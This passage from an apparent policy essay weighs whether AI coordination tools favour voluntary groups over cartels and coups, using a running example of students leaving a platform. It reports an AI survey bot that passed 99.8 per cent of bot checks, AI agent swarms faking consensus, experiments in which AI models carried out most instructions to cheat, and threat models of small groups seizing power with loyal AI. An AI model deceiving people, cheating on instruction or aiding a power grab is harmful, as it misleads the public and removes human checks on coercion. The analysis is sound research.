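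They can also answer surveys as if they were people. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI survey respondent that passed 99.8 per cent of the checks that researchers use to catch inattentive or automated participants. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers could have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election. An assistant that privately asks people whether they would leave a platform is open to the same manipulation. If it recruits them through an open link, its results may mainly reflect fake answers from somebody trying to mislead it.

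Researchers led by Daniel Thilo Schroeder warned in *Science* in January 2026 that large numbers of AI agents with lasting identities could gradually create an appearance of consensus. Such agents could join a community, make friends and adapt what they wrote to each audience. The article doesn't measure how many people such swarms have persuaded. But in the students' case, the agents could keep each student from leaving the old platform just by making her think that most of the others were happy there, without persuading anybody that the platform was good.

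The students can check names against a class list, but an open petition has none, and demanding official identification could frighten away the people who most need secrecy. A university or trade union could instead give each member one anonymous digital token, which would prove that its holder belonged to the group without revealing who she was. These tokens, each counted once, would keep out invented supporters, but they couldn't stop a real member from selling hers to the platform.

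## Whether AI helps voluntary coordination more than coercion

People who want AI to help groups coordinate mostly accept that cartels, bribers and extortionists could use the same tools. They expect the good to outweigh the harm for four reasons. Large, scattered groups have the most to gain from easier coordination. Honest groups can organise openly, while plotters need secrecy. If everyone has the tools, the many can use them against the few. Finally, somebody will build the tools anyway, so careful people should build them first.

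Forethought, a research group that studies how society might prepare for advanced AI, makes this case cautiously. It wants people to build "defence-favoured" coordination tools, chosen and designed with the risk of misuse in mind. Its examples include AI systems that chair discussions, settle disputes, and check whether an agency's public claims match its internal records. It thinks humanity may need some of these tools to get through the arrival of more powerful AI safely. But it also warns that AI companies could use them to collude, that a small group could use them to plot a coup, and that people could become more selfish once they rely on machines where they now rely on trust. Forethought says it isn't yet confident which tools are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

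Krier is more hopeful. He thinks AI delegates could replace much of what governments now do by command with bargains that people make voluntarily.

### Large groups have the most to gain

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often fail to pursue interests that small groups pursue easily. Each member of a large group gets a smaller share of the benefit, so she has less reason to contribute. A few members are also less likely to gain enough to make it worth doing the job for everybody. And organising gets harder as the number of people grows.

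Easier communication mainly reduces the work of organising. If an organiser has to talk to each person for ten minutes, five landlords take less than an hour, while 10,000 tenants take about 42 weeks of full-time work. An AI system that held all the conversations at once would save the tenants far more time than the landlords. But tenants who will get a lower rent whether or not they help can still leave the work to others.

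Olson's claim about size is only partly right. Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell showed in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) that size clearly hurts collective action only when the cost of a good rises with the number of people who share it. Lobbying for a new law costs about the same whether the law helps a thousand people or a million. Suppose one person in 100 is willing and able to pay for some shared good alone. A group of 10 has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, a group of 100 has a 63 per cent chance, and a group of 1,000 almost certainly includes one. Oliver and Marwell also cite a study of American campuses in which the number of students was the only significant predictor of demonstrations.

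A larger group may even need fewer contributors. In another of their examples, the users of a computer centre want a $125 program and would give $5 each on average. If everyone would give exactly $5, the program needs 25 contributors. If the amounts vary a little, the 20 most generous users can cover it in a group of 100, and the 16 most generous can in a group of 10,000. This calculation leaves out the problem of finding those 16 people, a task an AI assistant might do well. So large groups may be less helpless than Olson thought and still have a lot to gain from better ways to find willing contributors.

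AI could also take away one advantage of large groups. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, found that larger groups lobby more effectively if the cost of effort rises steeply enough, as it does when doubling your effort quadruples its cost. If one unit of effort costs 1, ten people who each put in 10 units have a total cost of 1,000, while 100 people who each put in 1 unit produce the same total effort at a cost of 100. But if anyone can rent extra AI agents at a fixed price, costs no longer rise this way, and ten people can buy as much effort as 100 for the same money. Esteban and Ray don't discuss AI, so the point about AI is an inference from their model.

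Small groups can also find it hard to coordinate. Five landlords can easily meet to fix rents, but because their cartel is illegal, they can't sue a member who undercuts it. A program that enforced their agreement without a court would give them a way to hold members to a deal, which lawful groups already have.

### Coercers may need fewer people

Rulers and plotters have traditionally needed the help of many soldiers, officials and staff, who could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this check. A small group that controlled the most capable systems, or had secretly made them loyal to itself, could seize power with far fewer helpers.

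If a plot needs 200 helpers and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the plot has about a 13 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI systems reliably did most of the work and the plotters needed only five people, that chance would rise to about 95 per cent. Better coordination among citizens may not make up for this, especially if protests were effective because soldiers were reluctant to fire on a crowd.

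Some experiments suggest that machines refuse instructions less often than people do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people write instructions for a human or AI agent that would report die rolls on their behalf, with higher reports earning more money. In a second task, the agent reported income subject to a 35 per cent tax, which went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent.

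In the die-roll task, three of the four models usually went on cheating unless the request ended with a sentence that flatly forbade misreporting. General reminders about honesty weren't enough. However, the stakes were small, and all four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how today's models would respond to a request for help with a coup.

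People also asked for more cheating when they didn't have to request it explicitly. About 95 per cent reported their own die rolls honestly, and about 75 per cent were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a program to follow. When they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. Similarly, a landlord who would never phone a rival to fix rents might tell an agent to maximise profit without asking how it will do so.

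One reply is that developers can train AI systems to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with them even if the request comes from Anthropic. The document isn't evidence of how the models actually behave.

Copies of the same model also differ from soldiers in that they will tend to obey an order together or refuse it together. If each of a thousand soldiers independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, about 100 will refuse. Training a model to refuse is a strong barrier if it works, but somebody who manages to undo that training can undo it in every copy at once.

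### Honest groups can organise in the open

The 100 students could count their supporters on a public page, but landlords fixing rents couldn't. Developers might therefore give everyone the open tools and restrict the confidential ones. Forethought considers transparent tools for group discussion unlikely to do much harm. Openness is one of the tests Anthropic gives Claude for judging whether a bid for power is legitimate, along with fair methods and accountability, but Anthropic says secrecy is only "often (though not always)" a warning sign.

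Many of the people these tools could help most need secrecy, including whistleblowers, dissidents, and employees who would sign a critical letter only if enough colleagues did. Suppose that 1,000 groups want to use a coordination tool and 50 of them have harmful plans. If 90 per cent of the harmful groups and 20 per cent of the others need secrecy, a ban on secret organising would stop 45 harmful groups and 190 harmless ones. Nobody seems to have measured the real figures. Comparing the number of groups stopped is also not enough to judge a ban, because one successful coup could do more damage than the loss of 190 petitions.

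Coercion and bribery can also be open. A threat works only if its victims know about it, and the old platform can stop an exodus without paying anything by telling every student about its promise of 11.

It may be more useful to ask how long a group needs secrecy. Conditional disclosure, which keeps names secret only until enough people have signed, suits an open letter but not a cartel, which needs permanent secrecy. It might also suit a coup well, since each officer may be willing to join only if enough others do, and the plotters intend to go public once they have the numbers. A tool that always publishes the names once enough people have signed would therefore shut out cartels, but somebody would still have to judge a group's purpose to tell a coup from a peaceful uprising.

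### Wide access helps the many against the few

Krier expects delegates to become cheap enough for everyone to have a good one. Work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies, and he points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anybody else's. He thinks the rich would also have to act more openly. For example, a billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access.

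The comparison with phones is weak because negotiations, unlike phone calls, are often contests. If both sides' delegates improve equally, the side with the better delegate keeps its advantage. In Anthropic's market experiment, stronger models got better prices than weaker ones, and the people they represented hardly noticed.

One reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog worried that a person with a more powerful agent could trick the payment system and bribe whoever came to enforce the rules. The same reader thought AI agents might differ in intelligence far more than people do. Another reader expected bottlenecks, because suppliers often have little to gain from spending computing power on bargaining with consumers.

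Krier concedes a government can break its bargains because no higher authority can enforce them. He hopes public records of every deal would make breaking them politically damaging, and that automated audits would expose corruption. Both safeguards depend on officials accepting the audits and voters caring about the results.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours also broadly favours these tools, but in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* it expects the most powerful people and organisations to get the best ones by default, and thinks that spreading them widely may take deliberate effort. Forethought is similarly concerned that tools that need a lot of computing power may help the wealthy long before they help whole societies.

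Equal access to AI assistants might still leave one party in control. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that power will collect with whoever runs the system that everyone else uses to make agreements. Even if all 100 students had equally good delegates, the company that ran their registry could still decide which exits they heard about.

The most encouraging evidence for wide access comes from Cason and Mui's laboratory experiment, in which victims resisted an exploitative leader far more often when they could write to each other freely. But the experiment involved two victims at a time, and no AI helped them coordinate or helped the leader divide them.

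### Somebody will build them anyway

Forethought thinks coordination tools will be so useful that people are almost certain to build them, and that careful builders can influence which versions appear. 80,000 Hours adds that having the tools even a few months sooner could matter, because tools for verifying agreements could help developers agree on safety commitments if they arrive before the most dangerous AI systems. It guesses that the tools will prevent harm more often than they enable it, because few people are malicious and most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or a failure to find a better deal.

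If a tool is inevitable, that is a reason to influence its design, but not necessarily to speed it up. The inevitability argument is also much stronger for some tools than for others. Forethought expects companies to build systems for negotiation, arbitration and finding partners because they can sell them, but thinks that confidential monitoring of agreements and public oversight of institutions may need money from charities or governments. A careful newcomer may therefore make little difference to the profitable tools. The unprofitable ones aren't inevitable, so building them needs a separate justification.

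80,000 Hours partly accepts this. It advises people to choose projects the market neglects that are more useful for good purposes than bad ones, and to get help judging each tool separately. For now, it would like only a few hundred more people working in the area.

Careful builders may also lose customers to careless ones. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Competition may reward agents that serve their users well, as Krier expects, but those could include agents that cheat outsiders.

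Even well-behaved tools could gradually do harm. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population in which people choose AI agents to deal with others for them. In the model, a technology that makes people cooperate more at first can gradually make cooperative people rarer, until few people still want the technology. This is close to Forethought's worry about selfishness, but the result is theoretical, and it concerns changes in the makeup of a population rather than in any one person's character.

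### Safeguards in the students' case

Only parts of the argument that AI helps voluntary coordination more than coercion rest on evidence. Researchers have studied how group size and free communication affect people, and how readily AI models cheat in small tasks. The claims about who needs secrecy, who will get the best tools and what companies will build are judgements. Nobody has measured how much the same AI system helps a group compared with somebody trying to coerce it. Builders therefore can't assume that AI will help voluntary coordination more overall, and they need safeguards against particular abuses.

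| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs | What it would do for the 100 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that signers are distinct people | Invented supporters | Excludes people without credentials | If 25 of 80 pledges were fake, the organiser would count only 55 and keep recruiting |
| Right to withdraw before the threshold | Hasty or pressured signatures that bind people | The platform can pay signers to withdraw | A student could back out at 55 signatures, but not at 60, when she would strand 59 others |
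| Check for harm to outsiders | Gains at other people's expense | Delay and exaggerated complaints | It would flag the exit that gains 60 students 600 and costs the other 40 800 |
| Published rules, private names | Secret changes to the terms, and retaliation | Opponents can read the rules too | Students could see that nobody has to move below 60, but the platform could design its bribe around that number |
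| Independent custody | Leaks, stolen deposits and false counts | Fees, and trustees who can't be reached | Trustees would hold the names and deposits, out of reach of the organiser and both platforms |
| Limits on promised payments | Bribes that work without costing anything | May rule out useful bonuses | A cap of 9 would block the platform's promise of 11 but allow the organiser's promise of 6 |

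The check for harm needs a rule about whose losses count. The old platform loses customers in any successful exit, so if its losses counted, it could object every time. A rule that ignored losses of things people had no right to keep would exclude the platform's losses, but it would also exclude those of the 40 students who lose their friends' company, since they have no right to that either. A milder check might only publish the expected losses and delay the move for a week. The 60 could use the week to offer the others compensation, and if they couldn't afford it, they would at least know what losses their move would probably cause.

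Splitting custody of the names among several trustees can be much safer than relying on one. Suppose each trustee independently has a 5 per cent chance of leaking whatever he can read. If any three of five must combine their parts of a key to read the list, the chance of a leak falls to about 0.1 per cent. This could decide whether people sign. In Cashman's example, wavering supporters needed to be more than 98 per cent sure that their names would stay secret. Five such trustees could meet that threshold, but a single trustee could not.

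Requiring all five trustees would be even more secure but much less reliable. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable on the day, all five will be available only 59 per cent of the time, while at least three will be available 99 per cent of the time. Five copies of one AI model wouldn't be a good substitute for five people, because a trick that worked on one copy would probably work on all of them.

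Limits on payments are the hardest to design. Requiring the platform to set aside the most it could owe, 451, would backfire, because the students would have more reason to believe its promise and the platform would get the money back when nobody left. Banning every payment that depends on what other people do would stop the bribe, but it would also ban refund bonuses.

A cap works in the example because the organiser only has to make up for a loss of 5, while the platform has to beat a gain of 10. If each student lost 12 from a failed exit, the organiser would need to promise more than the platform, and the same cap would help the platform instead. The platform could also avoid the cap by giving better service to everyone who stayed after 60 had left, which would turn the students' problem into the free-riding version.

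Most of these safeguards protect honest organisers from sabotage. They would do little to stop a cartel or a coup, whose members could choose a tool without them. Krier would have the law set the outer limits on what any agent may do, with providers setting rules within those limits and users choosing within both. A safeguard that exists only in one provider's rules is easy to avoid when users can switch to a laxer provider, so limits on payments and checks for harm would probably have to be law. A regulator could easily enforce such a law against a promise the platform made to all 100 students. It would have more trouble with the cheaper scheme, in which the platform quietly pays 42 of them not to sign, unless one of the 42 reported the offer.
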